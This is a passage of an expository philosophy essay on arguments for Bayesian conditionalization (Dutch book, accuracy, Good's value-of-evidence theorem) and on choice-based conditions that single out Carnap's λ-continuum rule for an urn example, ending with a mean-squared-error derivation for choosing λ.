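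A more important limit is that the argument requires the person to have a plan for updating. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* concedes that someone who chooses a new credence only after learning the evidence cannot be led into a sure loss, however they choose it. The bookmaker cannot tell which side of the bets to take without knowing in advance that Ed will move to 0.4 rather than 0.6. The argument therefore applies to rules, and perhaps to settled habits, but not to someone who happens to arrive at 0.4 on the day.

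### Closeness to the truth

Some philosophers think that losing money is the wrong sort of reason for changing a belief. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an argument that replaces money with accuracy. One common measure is the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. It gives a set of credences the penalty

sum over all propositions of (truth value − credence)²,

where the truth value is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A lower penalty means greater accuracy.

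Suppose Ben asks, before the first draw, which credence x he should plan to have in blue on the second if the first is blue. His credence in blue on that supposition is 1/2, so the expected penalty for this one proposition is

½(1 − x)² + ½x² = ¼ + (x − ½)².

With credence ½, the expected penalty is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.26 at Ed's 0.4. With any credence p, it is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x = p. A measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper if the expected penalty, calculated with any coherent set of credences, is lower for that set than for every alternative. Greaves and Wallace proved that, on any strictly proper measure, a plan has the lowest expected inaccuracy if and only if it conditionalizes.

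Pettigrew and Briggs ask why we should evaluate a person's plan for updating by their initial credences. If the only reason is that the credences are the person's own, violating conditionalization is like buying a lottery ticket, which is usually unwise but not inconsistent, and sometimes ends well. Their own argument uses no expectations. They add the penalty for a person's initial credences to the penalty for the credences the plan leads to, and compare the totals state by state. If the person doesn't plan to conditionalize, some other combination of initial credences and plan has a lower total in every state. If a coherent person plans to conditionalize, no other combination has a lower total in every state.

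For example, three of Ed's probabilities are 0.333 for a blue first ball, 0.167 for two blues, and 0.4 for a blue second ball after a blue first. An alternative plan replaces them with 0.343, 0.145 and 0.422, which fit conditionalization because 0.343 × 0.422 is about 0.145. The two plans are the same after a green or red first ball, so the later penalties in those cases can be left out.

| First two balls | Ed's penalty | Penalty for the alternative |
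|---|---|---|
| Blue, then blue | 1.4989 | 1.4972 |
| Blue, then another colour | 0.6322 | 0.6307 |
| Another colour first | 0.1389 | 0.1386 |

The differences are tiny, but Ed could calculate before seeing any balls that the alternative would be closer to the truth. That does not mean he should adopt it, because nothing he knows supports a credence of 0.343 in blue rather than 1/3. The table shows only that his combination has a defect that Ben's lacks.

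The philosopher Michael Nielsen showed by counterexample that one claim in the original theorem is false. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits the theorem to Briggs and Pettigrew, with an improvement by Nielsen.

A sceptic can still refuse to add earlier and later penalties together. Ed's credences are coherent at each moment, so no alternative beats them in every state at that moment, and the sceptic may hold that nothing else matters. Pettigrew and Briggs admit they are not sure how to settle this dispute. But the sceptic's view is awkward for anyone who plans how to update, since there is little point in planning later credences without caring how accurate they will be.

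### Free evidence

After the six draws, Ben's credence in blue is 5/9 for the seventh ball and for the eighth. Suppose he can pay 54p for a bet that returns £1 if the eighth ball is blue, and he can decide either now or after watching the seventh draw for free. If he must decide now, he buys the bet, with an expected gain of 1.6p. If he watches first, he has a 5/9 probability of seeing a blue ball, in which case he will raise his credence to 0.6 and buy, with an expected gain of 6p. Otherwise his credence will fall to 0.5 and he will decline. Watching first therefore has an expected gain of 5/9 × 6p, or 3.3p, about twice that of deciding now. At a price of 45p, he would buy the bet whatever the colour of the seventh ball, so watching would not change his expected gain.

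I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible pieces of evidence and A ranges over the available acts, then

max over A of [Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × EU(A | Eᵢ)] ≤ Σ Cr(Eᵢ) × [max over A of EU(A | Eᵢ)].

The left side is the value of choosing an act now, and the right side is the value of waiting for the evidence and then choosing the best act. The right side cannot be smaller, because a person who waits can still choose the act they would have chosen now, whatever the evidence.

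Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies an article that Hosiasson published in 1931 as another forerunner. Good was also answering a question that Carnap's requirement of total evidence leaves open, which is why Ben should prefer a probability based on all six of his draws to one based on only four. The two probabilities are equally correct relative to the draws they are based on, but Good's answer is that Ben can expect to choose better if he uses all six.

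The theorem assumes that the person will conditionalize, and it becomes an argument for conditionalization when we drop that assumption. Suppose Ben planned to fall to 0.4 after a green or red ball, instead of 0.5. At 45p, buying the bet now is worth 10.6p to him. Watching the seventh draw first is worth only 8.3p, because he would then buy only after a blue ball. By his own present credences, he should pay up to 2.2p *not* to see the ball. For any plan that departs from conditionalization, we can construct a similar choice where the planner would rather avoid free evidence. The same is true of people who merely fear that they will overreact to news, though for them avoiding it may be sensible.

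Evidence can also be harmful for reasons unrelated to how a person updates. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and attributes the problem to the proof's presuppositions. Pruss (2026) gives the example of testing a car by starting it. The test uses fuel, and one can set up a bet on the car so that the loss of fuel outweighs the value of the information. Pruss also warns against trying to exclude such cases by requiring that each wager have the same expected utility whether or not one has looked. Suppose a coin has been tossed and a wager pays a dollar on heads. The wager is worth 50 cents to someone who hasn't looked, but a dollar to someone who looked and then chose it, because that person will have seen heads. The requirement therefore fails in the sort of case where looking is plainly a good idea. Instead, the wager's payoff in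 each state of the world has to stay fixed, and watching a ball come out of an urn doesn't change that payoff.

Ahmed and Salow propose different advice in *Don't Look Now*. People should make their act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. Looking does this for Ben, because he will buy if he sees a blue ball and decline if he sees any other.

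Good's theorem also fails for some people who have intervals instead of single credences, as *Can free evidence be bad?* points out. Suppose Cleo knows that a coin is fair, but under the imprecise Dirichlet model her probability for blue on the first draw runs from 0 to 1. She buys a bet only if it is worth its price at the low end of her interval, so she is willing to pay 40p for a £1 bet on heads. Now someone offers to tell her whether "heads" and "blue" have the same truth value. If they do, heads is exactly as probable as blue. If they don't, it is as probable as not-blue. She has reason to decline the offer, because either answer would widen her probability for heads to the whole interval from 0 to 1, and she would then refuse a bet that now looks good to her.

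### What Ben expects to learn

In their standard form, all four arguments assume that a person knows in advance a list of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which is true. Such a list is called a partition. The arguments also assume that the person will become certain of the true item and learn nothing more. The possible colours of the next ball form a partition, so the urn example satisfies these assumptions as long as Ben can see clearly.

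Messages about the urn need not form a partition. Suppose the owner hides the seventh ball and names a colour that it isn't, but never says "not blue". The possible messages are then "not red" and "not green", which are both true of a blue ball. If the ball is blue, the owner tosses a coin to choose between them. Ben hears "not red". If he conditionalizes on the ball's not being red, his credence in blue rises from 5/9 to 5/7. But a blue ball would produce this message only half the time and a green one every time, so his credence should stay at 5/9. His expected quadratic penalty for blue is 0.247 if he stays at 5/9 and 0.272 if he moves to 5/7.

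Schoenfield (2017) challenges Greaves and Wallace with cases in which the possible pieces of evidence do not form a partition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the plan with the greatest expected accuracy in such cases is to conditionalize on the fact that one received the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. This is a small change for Ben, who can tell which message he heard. The plan is less helpful when a person cannot tell exactly what evidence they have, and Dmitri Gallow objects that they may then be unable to carry it out.

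The assumption that the evidence is true also matters. If Ed mistakes a green first ball for a blue one, he sells back his bet on two blues for 40p and also wins the bet that the first ball would not be blue, so he makes a profit. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with noticing that the standard arguments assume there are no such errors, and with a version of the betting argument that allows for them. The more general arguments rest on the requirement that a person's present credences be a weighted average of the credences they might come to have. Ed violates this requirement. Since he gives a blue first ball a credence of 1/3, the weight on his "blue" response must be 1/3. His average later credence in blue on the second draw is then 1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 0.3. His present credence is 1/3, which is higher by 1/30, the same amount as the bookmaker's profit.

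If Ben is not certain of anything specific, as with the ball in poor light, the accuracy argument no longer supports Jeffrey's rule, which many Bayesians would choose. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, show that minimizing expected quadratic inaccuracy leads to a different rule, and they conclude that Jeffrey's rule is sometimes illegitimate. Other philosophers conclude instead that something is wrong with the quadratic measure.

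### More than one permitted response

The arguments also assume that a plan prescribes a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew calls this deterministic updating and finds it poorly motivated. Bayesians who let people start from almost any coherent credences need a reason to allow them no freedom in how they update.

Suppose Gus starts with Ben's credences but adopts a looser plan. If the first ball is blue, he may move to either 0.4 or 0.6 for blue on the second, whichever seems right at the time. Conditionalization requires 0.5, which his plan doesn't permit. Yet the bookmaker cannot guarantee that Gus loses money. If Gus buys the refundable bet for 50p, he may sell it at a loss of 10p or a gain of 10p, and nobody knows which in advance. Since 0.5 is the average of 0.4 and 0.6, his initial credences are a weighted average of the ones he might adopt. Pettigrew proves that such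 bets cannot guarantee a loss for anyone whose plan has this property.

This greatly weakens the betting argument. Almost any change of credence, including Ed's move to 0.4, could belong to some plan of this kind. Without the assumption of deterministic updating, the argument shows only that someone's actual response must include becoming certain of what they learned.

The arguments from expected utility and accuracy do better, but only on one way of evaluating Gus's plan. If we average the penalties for his two responses, his expected penalty after a blue ball is 0.26, compared with Ben's 0.25, so he should prefer to conditionalize. But we could instead extend his initial credences to cover his own future responses. He might believe that he will go to 0.6 exactly when blue really is more likely, and by those extended credences his plan is as good as any. Pettigrew sees no argument that rules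 out this second method.

The second way seems far-fetched for the urn, because Gus would have to believe that his mood after the first draw is evidence about the colour of the second ball. But an objection to that odd belief is an objection to his initial credences, not to his consistency.

### From the plan to the later credence

Suppose Ed accepts all this before the first draw and plans to conditionalize. The ball is blue, but he now feels that 0.4 is right after all. To criticize him, we need the further principle that people should carry out their earlier plans unless something happens that they had not allowed for.

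Pettigrew and Briggs doubt that this always holds. They describe someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind in the afternoon and sells the tickets to a friend for slightly less. Never buying them would have been better whatever happened, but changing one's mind is not irrational. On this view, it is irrational for Ed to combine his initial credences with his later one, but that doesn't settle which of them he should give up. It does not follow that someone who already has the initial credences must move to 0.5, since the initial credences might have been the mistake.

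Leitgeb and Pettigrew try to do without plans. Their reasoning starts once the evidence is in. Ed now knows that the first ball was blue, so two possibilities remain, blue and then blue or blue and then another colour, and his old credence in each was 1/6. He should choose the new credence x that minimizes the expected penalty over these two alone,

1/6 × (1 − x)² + 1/6 × x²,

and the answer is again 1/2. The result concerns what Ed should believe now, whatever he once intended.

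The weak point is the use of the old credences as weights. They add up to 1/3 because Ed held them before he had the evidence, and it is not obvious why he should still consult them. Pettigrew has wavered on this, giving up the argument and then returning to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). In favour of the old credences, the blue ball gave Ed no reason to think that they were wrong about how the two remaining possibilities compare. If he has found such a reason, he is in the situation Levi described, where a person revises the rule as well as the credence.

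### People who dislike risk

Most of the arguments also assume that a rational person maximizes expected utility. Lara Buchak has defended a rival theory that lets people give extra weight to bad results. To value a gamble, a person starts with the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probability.

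Suppose Hana has Ben's credences after six draws and squares her probabilities in this way. For 30p she can buy a bet that pays £1 if the eighth ball is blue. If she buys without watching the seventh draw, the bet is worth −30p + (5/9)² × 100p, or about +0.9p, so she buys. If she watches first, she will buy after a blue ball, since 0.6² is 0.36, and decline after any other, since 0.5² is 0.25. She would then lose 30p with probability 2/9, break even with probability 4/9 and gain 70p with probability 1/3. This prospect is worth −30p + (7/9)² × 30p + (1/3)² × 70p, or about −4.1p. So although Hana conditionalizes, she would rather not see the seventh ball. She is also dynamically inconsistent, since before the draw she prefers to buy whatever its colour, but after a green ball she would refuse.

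One can take this as a reason to reject Buchak's theory or to doubt that free evidence is always welcome. Citing Good's theorem against Hana would beg the question, because its proof uses the principle she denies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that the risk-sensitive counterpart of Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument supports a different rule, while the counterpart of Leitgeb and Pettigrew's still supports conditionalization. Sensitivity to risk doesn't affect the dominance argument, which compares penalties state by state and uses no expectations. It therefore seems the strongest of the four for someone like Hana, provided she agrees that earlier and later accuracy can be added.

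### The weight of the prior

Ed can answer all of these arguments and still move to 0.4 after a blue ball by switching from λ = 3 to λ = 9, which lowers his initial credence in two blues from 1/6 to 2/15. Moving to 0.4 is then conditionalization, because (2/15) ÷ (1/3) = 0.4. He would also have to put blue at 0.3 instead of 1/4 after a green or red ball. His credence in blue on the first draw stays at 1/3, as it does for every positive λ when the three colours have equal priors.

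| λ | Credence that the first two balls are blue | Credence in blue on the second draw after a blue first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 2/15 | 2/5 |
| without limit | 1/9 | 1/3 |

A person in any row can have consistent plans, avoid a sure loss to a bookmaker, expect their own plan to be the most accurate, and welcome free evidence. The arguments constrain how the last column follows from the one before it, but they give no reason to prefer one row to another. Any reason to choose a particular λ must therefore come from further conditions on the prior.

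Leitgeb and Pettigrew do derive a prior from accuracy, one that treats all possible worlds as equally probable. They present the derivation tentatively, because it needs a strong extra assumption that a critic could say begs the question. Even if the assumption is granted, the result would be unwelcome for the urn. If the possible worlds are the sequences of colours, the prior is the one in the bottom row of the table, held by Dora, who never learns.

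## Conditions on choice that single out Carnap's rule

The arguments for conditionalization do not determine Ben's prior, so singling out Carnap's rule requires further conditions on that prior. It is useful to state these conditions in terms of choices between bets, because an observer can offer Ben two tickets and see which one he takes, even if Ben cannot say what λ he uses.

Carnap also used decision theory, but he started from the probabilities and asked how a person should act on them. French describes several rules that Carnap tried in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, such as acting on whatever is very probable, acting on whatever is most probable, and maximizing the expected gain in money. Each led to bad choices in some example. Maximizing money, for instance, ignores the difference between staking a few pounds and one's life savings. Carnap settled on maximizing expected utility.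 By "rational" he meant little more here than learning from experience.

According to *Belief in Causation* (Kaneko, 2012), Carnap later saw decision theory, rather than natural science, as the main field for his inductive logic. In an example that Kaneko adapts from Carnap, a bookseller can order a book that will earn 100 euros if a customer comes and lose 40 if nobody does. If inductive logic gives a customer a probability of 0.3 based on past sales, ordering has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2 euros, so the bookseller should order. Decision theorists can also infer a person's probabilities from their choices.

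### From preferences to probabilities

If Ben would rather have a ticket that pays £10 on blue than one that pays £10 on green, he considers blue more probable. Turning such comparisons into numerical probabilities takes further assumptions. De Finetti inferred the probabilities from the prices people would pay for bets, which works only if money has constant marginal utility.

Savage removed that restriction in 1954. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out his conditions for acts with finitely many possible results:

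- The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same result in some event, changing that shared result does not change the preference between them.
- Putting a better prize on an event makes an act better, unless the person treats the event as impossible.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- The person is not indifferent between all results.
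- If the person prefers act f to act g, then for any result, however good or bad, it is possible to divide the states so finely that putting this result into either act on any one part leaves the preference unchanged.

Numerical credences come mainly from the last condition. Suppose Ben also considers ten tosses of a fair coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. He would rather bet on blue than on a list of 568 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 569 than on blue. His credence in blue is therefore between 0.5547 and 0.5557. More tosses would narrow the range.

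This condition also requires infinitely many states. A single draw from the urn has only three, and Ben gives each a positive probability. He prefers £10 on blue to £10 on green, but he would change his mind if the green ticket also paid a million pounds on red. Savage thought adding a coin would meet the requirement. Suppes (1956) disagreed in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*. His example is a bread distributor who must order 700, 800 or 900 loaves without knowing whether it will rain. The distributor doesn't believe a coin has anything to do with rain, so it is misleading to build the possible states of the weather around coin tosses. Suppes called assumptions of this kind structure axioms and distinguished them from rationality axioms. Someone whose situation offers too few states or options is not irrational, but the theory doesn't apply to them.

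Savage's theory also needs acts that have the same result in every state. Suppes illustrated the difficulty with Savage's own example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and suspects that the sixth is rotten. The theory requires the cook to have a preference about an act that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten, and it is hard to say what choosing it would involve. Ben doesn't face this problem because the prizes are money, so such an act just pays a fixed sum.

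Abdellaoui and Wakker replace Savage's last condition with weaker ones that allow some finite cases, such as equally probable states with two prizes. Ben's single draw still fails them, because no part of "blue" is exactly as probable as "green". Structural assumptions are hard to avoid altogether. In *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability* (1960), Suppes reports a proof by himself and the logician Dana Scott that, even for two equally probable states and finite sets of results, no finite list of axioms in elementary logic characterizes expected utility unless some of them assert that something exists.

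### Measuring utility by trade-offs

Other theorists need only finitely many states because they use finely graded prizes instead of finely graded events. Gul (1992), in *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states*, relies on continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom. The independence axiom comes from the theory of gambles with known probabilities, and requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverse the preference between them. Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying Savage's …*, begin by measuring utility.

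Their method works even if nobody knows the person's probabilities. Suppose Ben is indifferent between the two tickets in each row of this table.

| One ticket | Another ticket |
|---|---|
| £1 if it rains tomorrow, nothing if it stays dry | nothing if it rains, £4 if it stays dry |
| £4 if it rains, nothing if it stays dry | £1 if it rains, £4 if it stays dry |

In both rows, the ticket on the left pays £4 less in dry weather. Getting £1 instead of nothing in the rain makes up for this in the top row, and getting £4 instead of £1 does so in the bottom row. If r is Ben's credence in rain, then

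r[U(1) − U(0)] = (1 − r)[U(4) − U(0)],

r[U(4) − U(1)] = (1 − r)[U(4) − U(0)].

The right sides are equal, so the step from £1 to £4 is worth as much to Ben as the step from nothing to £1, whatever r is. If we take this step as the unit of utility, £4 is two units above nothing and the top equation becomes r = 2(1 − r), so we can also infer from the same choices that his credence in rain is 2/3.

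Further questions of this kind might give £9, £16, £25 and so on up to £81, which is nine steps above nothing. Suppose Ben considers £25 for certain as good as a ticket that pays £81 if the seventh ball is blue. The ticket is then worth five steps out of nine, so his credence in blue is 5/9. Dividing the price by the prize would have given 25/81, or 0.31.

In Köbberling and Wakker's own example, about an election, a person's choices imply that getting $310 instead of $200 is as big an improvement as getting $520 instead of $400. They require that such measurements never contradict one another, a condition called trade-off consistency. If Ben's choices about rain imply that £4 is one step above £1, his choices about a coin must not imply that £5 is one step above £1. A person who can rank all options transitively, prefers more money to less, and does not react sharply to tiny changes in the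 prizes maximizes expected utility if and only if trade-off consistency holds.

*Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2003) proves a more general version, in which the structural assumptions concern prizes. For example, if one prize makes a ticket better than an alternative and another makes it worse, some prize in between must make the ticket and the alternative equally good. The probabilities are unique if at least two states affect the person's preferences. This foundation therefore covers the 2,187 colour sequences of seven draws without coin tosses, but it needs a fine scale of prizes.

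People who give extra weight to bad results, as Hana does, can violate this condition, because the weight they give an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse prize. Wakker (2026) also points out in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions* that an improvement must have the same value whichever event it depends on. Without that requirement, Ben could enjoy winning money more when the ball was blue, and an observer could mistake this for a higher credence in blue.

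### Johnson's assumptions as preferences

Once utility is fixed, decision theorists can restate each assumption of Johnson's theorem as a condition on choice. Exchangeability becomes a condition about swapping prizes. Suppose a ticket pays Ben £25 if the first three balls are blue, blue, green, and £4 if they are green, blue, blue. Since the two sequences have the same composition, he should not care if someone swaps the prizes. On the utility scale the prizes are worth five steps and two. If s and t are the probabilities of the two sequences, his indifference means that

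5s + 2t = 2s + 5t,

so s equals t. Any two prizes that Ben does not value equally would give the same result.

The sufficientness postulate becomes a condition on what a ticket is worth after a sample. Suppose that after a sample of four blue balls, one green and one red, Ben values an £81 ticket on blue at £25. He must then also value it at £25 after a sample of four blue balls and two green. The worth of a given ticket on blue, green or red may depend only on the number of balls of that colour in the sample and the size of the sample.

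The swapping condition applies to choices made before the first draw, and the condition on counts applies to choices made after a sample. Consistent plans connect the two by ensuring that the value a person places on a ticket after a sample matches the conditional probability in their initial credences. Without consistent plans, Ben could be indifferent to every swap before the first draw and still act on λ = 3 after six draws and λ = 30 after seven.

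The last two conditions are minor. First, Ben must be willing to pay something for a ticket on any finite sequence of colours, which gives every such sequence a positive probability. Second, a ticket on blue must be worth more to him after a blue ball than after a green one, which excludes Dora.

Johnson's proof uses the fact that the probabilities of the three colours add up to 1. The corresponding fact about choice is that holding an £81 ticket on each of the three colours amounts to having £81 for certain. After the six draws, the single tickets are worth £25, £4 and £4 to Ben. These sums come to only £33, but their utilities are five, two and two steps, which add up to the full nine. The rest of the proof then applies, so the utility of a ticket on any colour, as a fraction of the prize's utility, follows Carnap's rule, with γ_i as that fraction before the first draw. For Ben, a ticket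 on each colour was then worth £9, or three steps out of nine.

### Testing the rule on a second sample

An observer can use known chances to test these conditions without measuring utility. After the six draws, the observer offers Ben a choice between £81 if the next ball is blue and £81 if he draws a marked disc from a bag of nine, five of them marked. The prize is the same either way, so his utility for money doesn't matter. If he is indifferent, his probability for blue is 5/9, and solving Carnap's rule for λ gives (4 − 6 × 5/9)/(5/9 − 1/3) = 3.

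This answer alone cannot conflict with the rule, but it determines how Ben must value bets after every other sample. If six more draws bring the total to eight blue balls in twelve, he must value the ticket on blue like a chance of (8 + 1)/(12 + 3), or 0.6, so he should be indifferent between it and a ticket on a bag in which six discs out of ten are marked. The table shows what three possible answers commit a person to, if that person began by treating the colours alike.

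| Answer after four blue in six | λ | After eight blue in twelve | After six blue in six | After no blue in six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.556 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.630 | 0.867 | 0.067 |

Suppose Ben says 5/9 again after eight blue balls in twelve draws. His λ has then risen to 6, and he has probably looked only at the proportion of blue balls, which is two thirds in both samples. Small departures from the rule's prediction are less significant. If his answer after six draws had been 0.54 or 0.57, λ would have been about 3.7 or 2.5, and the prediction for the larger sample would have been 0.59 or 0.61. Imprecision in his first answer could therefore explain a second answer of 0.61, but not one of 0.7, because no positive λ gives a probability above two thirds.

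Carnap had a similar view of how to assess a person's beliefs. He compared it to judging someone's morality, where we study the person's character and not only a few acts. He thought we should likewise study how a person forms beliefs from evidence, because we can learn little about that from a single belief.

If Ben fails the test, the observer would have to check the conditions one at a time to find which he violates, by rearranging the order of the draws or changing a red ball to green. The test also assumes that he has no special preference for known chances. If he has one, he will match blue, green and red with chances that add up to less than 1, which the observer can check.

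Suppes thought that introducing a random device defeats the purpose of a theory like Savage's, which is supposed to cover decisions where chance mechanisms are out of place. This objection matters for the bread distributor but much less for an urn, which is already a chance mechanism.

### Merging bodies of data

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, reach a formula like Carnap's from a different condition. They consider a physician predicting how a treatment will work for a new patient. The physician has records of earlier patients, but few are exactly like the new one in age, heart condition and so on, so the physician might give more weight to the more similar patients.

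Their main axiom concerns what happens when someone puts two sets of records together. If D and E are the two sets, and p(D) and p(E) are the probabilities a person would assign on the basis of each, the probabilities for the combined set must be a weighted average,

p(D and E) = μp(D) + (1 − μ)p(E),

for some μ strictly between 0 and 1. In terms of choice, if each set of records on its own would lead the person to prefer one act to another, both together must do so too. A further axiom makes the order of the records irrelevant. If there are at least three possible results and the probabilities don't all lie on a single line, these axioms imply that

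p(D) = [sum over cases c of s(c) × p̂(c)]/[sum over cases c of s(c)],

where p̂(c) is the probability assignment that case c would support by itself and s(c) is its weight, which Billot and colleagues interpret as its similarity to the case at hand.

Carnap's rule fits this formula if we count the prior as one more case. Each ball has weight 1 and supports its own colour with probability 1, while the prior has weight λ and supports each colour i with probability γ_i. For Ben's six draws, the weighted average for blue is (3 × 1/3 + 4 × 1)/(3 + 6), which is again 5/9.

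However, the prior must be counted only once. If Ben draws two separate samples of six balls, each with four blue, he gives blue a probability of 5/9 on the basis of either one alone. The axiom would then require 5/9 for both together, because any weighted average of 5/9 and 5/9 is 5/9. But his probability after all twelve draws is 0.6. If a bet on blue cost 0.58 units of utility for a prize of one unit, he would decline it after seeing only one sample and buy it after seeing both.

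There is nothing wrong with that, because the prior has a third of the total weight after either sample alone but only a fifth after both. The conflict disappears if only one set of data includes the prior. That set gives 5/9 with a weight of 9, and the other six draws give 2/3 with a weight of 6, so the average is (9 × 5/9 + 6 × 2/3)/15, or 0.6. The axiom is therefore reasonable for records that leave out the prior or include it only once, but not for the opinions of someone who applies the same prior to each sample.

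The formula is also more general than Carnap's rule because the weights can differ. If draws from another urn have weight 0.5, the formula gives Huttegger's result for two urns, in which one blue ball in six from the second urn lowered Ben's probability to 0.46. A blue ball from either urn supports the same assignment in that example, but with a different weight. Wang (2019), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies: A Comment*, strengthens the theorem to cover situations where several cases lead to the same assignment.

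Weights that depend on colour violate the swapping condition. Suppose someone counts each red ball as two observations and every other ball as one, but otherwise agrees with Ben. The order of past draws still makes no difference to the next prediction, so both of Billot and colleagues' axioms hold. But before the first draw, this person gives blue and then red a probability of 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and red and then blue a probability of 1/3 × 1/5, or 1/15, so they would care about swapping the prizes on the two sequences. If plans are consistent and each ball counts only towards its own colour, the swapping condition requires equal weights, and Carnap's rule follows without the sufficientness postulate as a separate assumption.

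The merging axiom has limits even for bare records. After a single observation, the method gives the observed result a probability of 1, as the straight rule does, so Billot and colleagues recommend the method for large databases. They also expect the axiom to fail when someone estimates a coin's bias and uses the estimate to predict several tosses. For example, if one set of records contains ten heads and another contains ten tails, a person who equates the coin's bias with the observed frequency gives "one head and one tail in the next two tosses" a probability of 0 on either set alone, but 1/2 on both together. The answer of 1/2 is sensible, but it violates the axiom, which requires an average of the two separate probabilities and therefore gives 0.

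The axioms also don't determine how similar two cases are. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes estimating the weights from the data. This makes them less arbitrary, but if they keep changing as data arrive, the merging axiom may no longer hold. *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* extends the axiom to people who use a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.

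### Demands of rationality and opinions about the urn

The conditions that lead to Carnap's rule have different kinds of support. Transitive preferences, consistent trade-offs and consistent plans are plausible demands of rationality, because anyone who violates them has conflicting preferences. These demands are still open to dispute, since Hana gives up consistent trade-offs to avoid bad results, and someone with probability intervals instead of precise credences may be unable to rank every pair of bets. The requirement that prizes come in fine gradations is what Suppes calls a structure axiom, and it is not a requirement of rationality.

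The swapping condition and the condition on counts belong in neither group. In 1960 Suppes proposed a formal test for a pure axiom of rationality: it must still hold when we remove some of the available acts. Both conditions pass, since removing tickets cannot create a swap that Ben cares about or make a ticket's worth depend on something new. But a rational person with different information could reject either condition. If the owner stopped shaking the urn, Ben would have good reason to prefer the larger prize on one order of the colours rather than another.

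The condition on counts contains a good deal of opinion, as the case of an owner who often uses only two colours shows. Ivy thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner used only two colours, with each pair of colours equally probable and every mixture of the two equally probable. Otherwise she agrees with Ben. Her credences treat the colours alike and ignore the order of the draws, and she conditionalizes. After four blue balls, one green and one red, she knows that the urn contains all three colours, so her probability for blue is 5/9. After four blue and two green, her credence that there are only two colours rises to 4/7, and her probability for blue is 4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 5/9, or about 0.60. She would pay more for a ticket on blue in the second case, although both samples have four blue balls in six draws, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making.

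Carnap would have counted the swapping condition as a requirement of rationality. He argued, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "logic should not discriminate between the individuals". If Ben's evidence concerns only the first six balls, it has the same logical relation to "the eighth ball is blue" as to "the ninth ball is blue", so he has no reason to prefer a bet on one to a bet on the other. But Carnap restricted this requirement to individuals of the same logical nature, and made an exception for languages whose names for individuals reflect an underlying order. Numbered draws come close to that exception, because their numbers record an order in time. Someone who suspects that the owner shakes less thoroughly as the draws go on has a reason to treat early and late draws differently.

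Even if we accept Carnap's argument, it doesn't support the condition on counts, because Ivy treats all the draws alike and still violates that condition. Stating the condition as a preference gives no new reason to accept it, but helps people find out whether they hold the opinion it expresses. Ben might agree in the abstract that only the number of blue balls matters, and then notice that he would pay more for the ticket when no red ball has appeared. In that case he should give up Carnap's rule for this urn, whatever value of λ the test assigned to him.

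## Choosing the weight of the prior by its expected error

An observer can infer Ben's λ from his choices, but not whether a different value would make his estimates more accurate. Carnap addressed this question in 1952 with a second use of decision theory. The act is now the choice of λ, the state of the world is the true mixture in the urn, and the loss is the squared error of the resulting estimate. Ben's 5/9 counts as an estimate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Carnap held that a probability based on evidence is also an estimate of a relative frequency.

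This squared error is the part of the expected quadratic penalty that Ben can reduce. The rest is r(1 − r), where r is the true share of blue, and comes from the randomness of the next draw.

### Variance and bias

Suppose Ben draws n balls and X of them are blue. Over all the samples he might draw, X has an average of nr and a variance of nr(1 − r). If he treats all k colours alike, Carnap's rule gives the estimate (X + λ/k)/(n + λ). The average of this estimate differs from r by

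bias = λ(1/k − r)/(n + λ),

and the estimate varies around its own average with

variance = nr(1 − r)/(n + λ)².

The error in any one sample is the bias plus that sample's deviation from the average estimate. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which vanishes on averaging because the deviations average zero. The mean squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared bias:

[nr(1 − r) + λ²(1/k − r)²]/(n + λ)².

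A larger λ makes the estimate depend less on the luck of the draw but pulls it further towards 1/k. To find the best compromise for all colours together, add up their errors. Since the shares sum to 1, the terms r(1 − r) add up to 1 − Σr², and the terms (1/k − r)² add up to Σr² − 1/k. The total is

[n(1 − Σr²) + λ²(Σr² − 1/k)]/(n + λ)².

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = (1 − Σr²)/(Σr² − 1/k).

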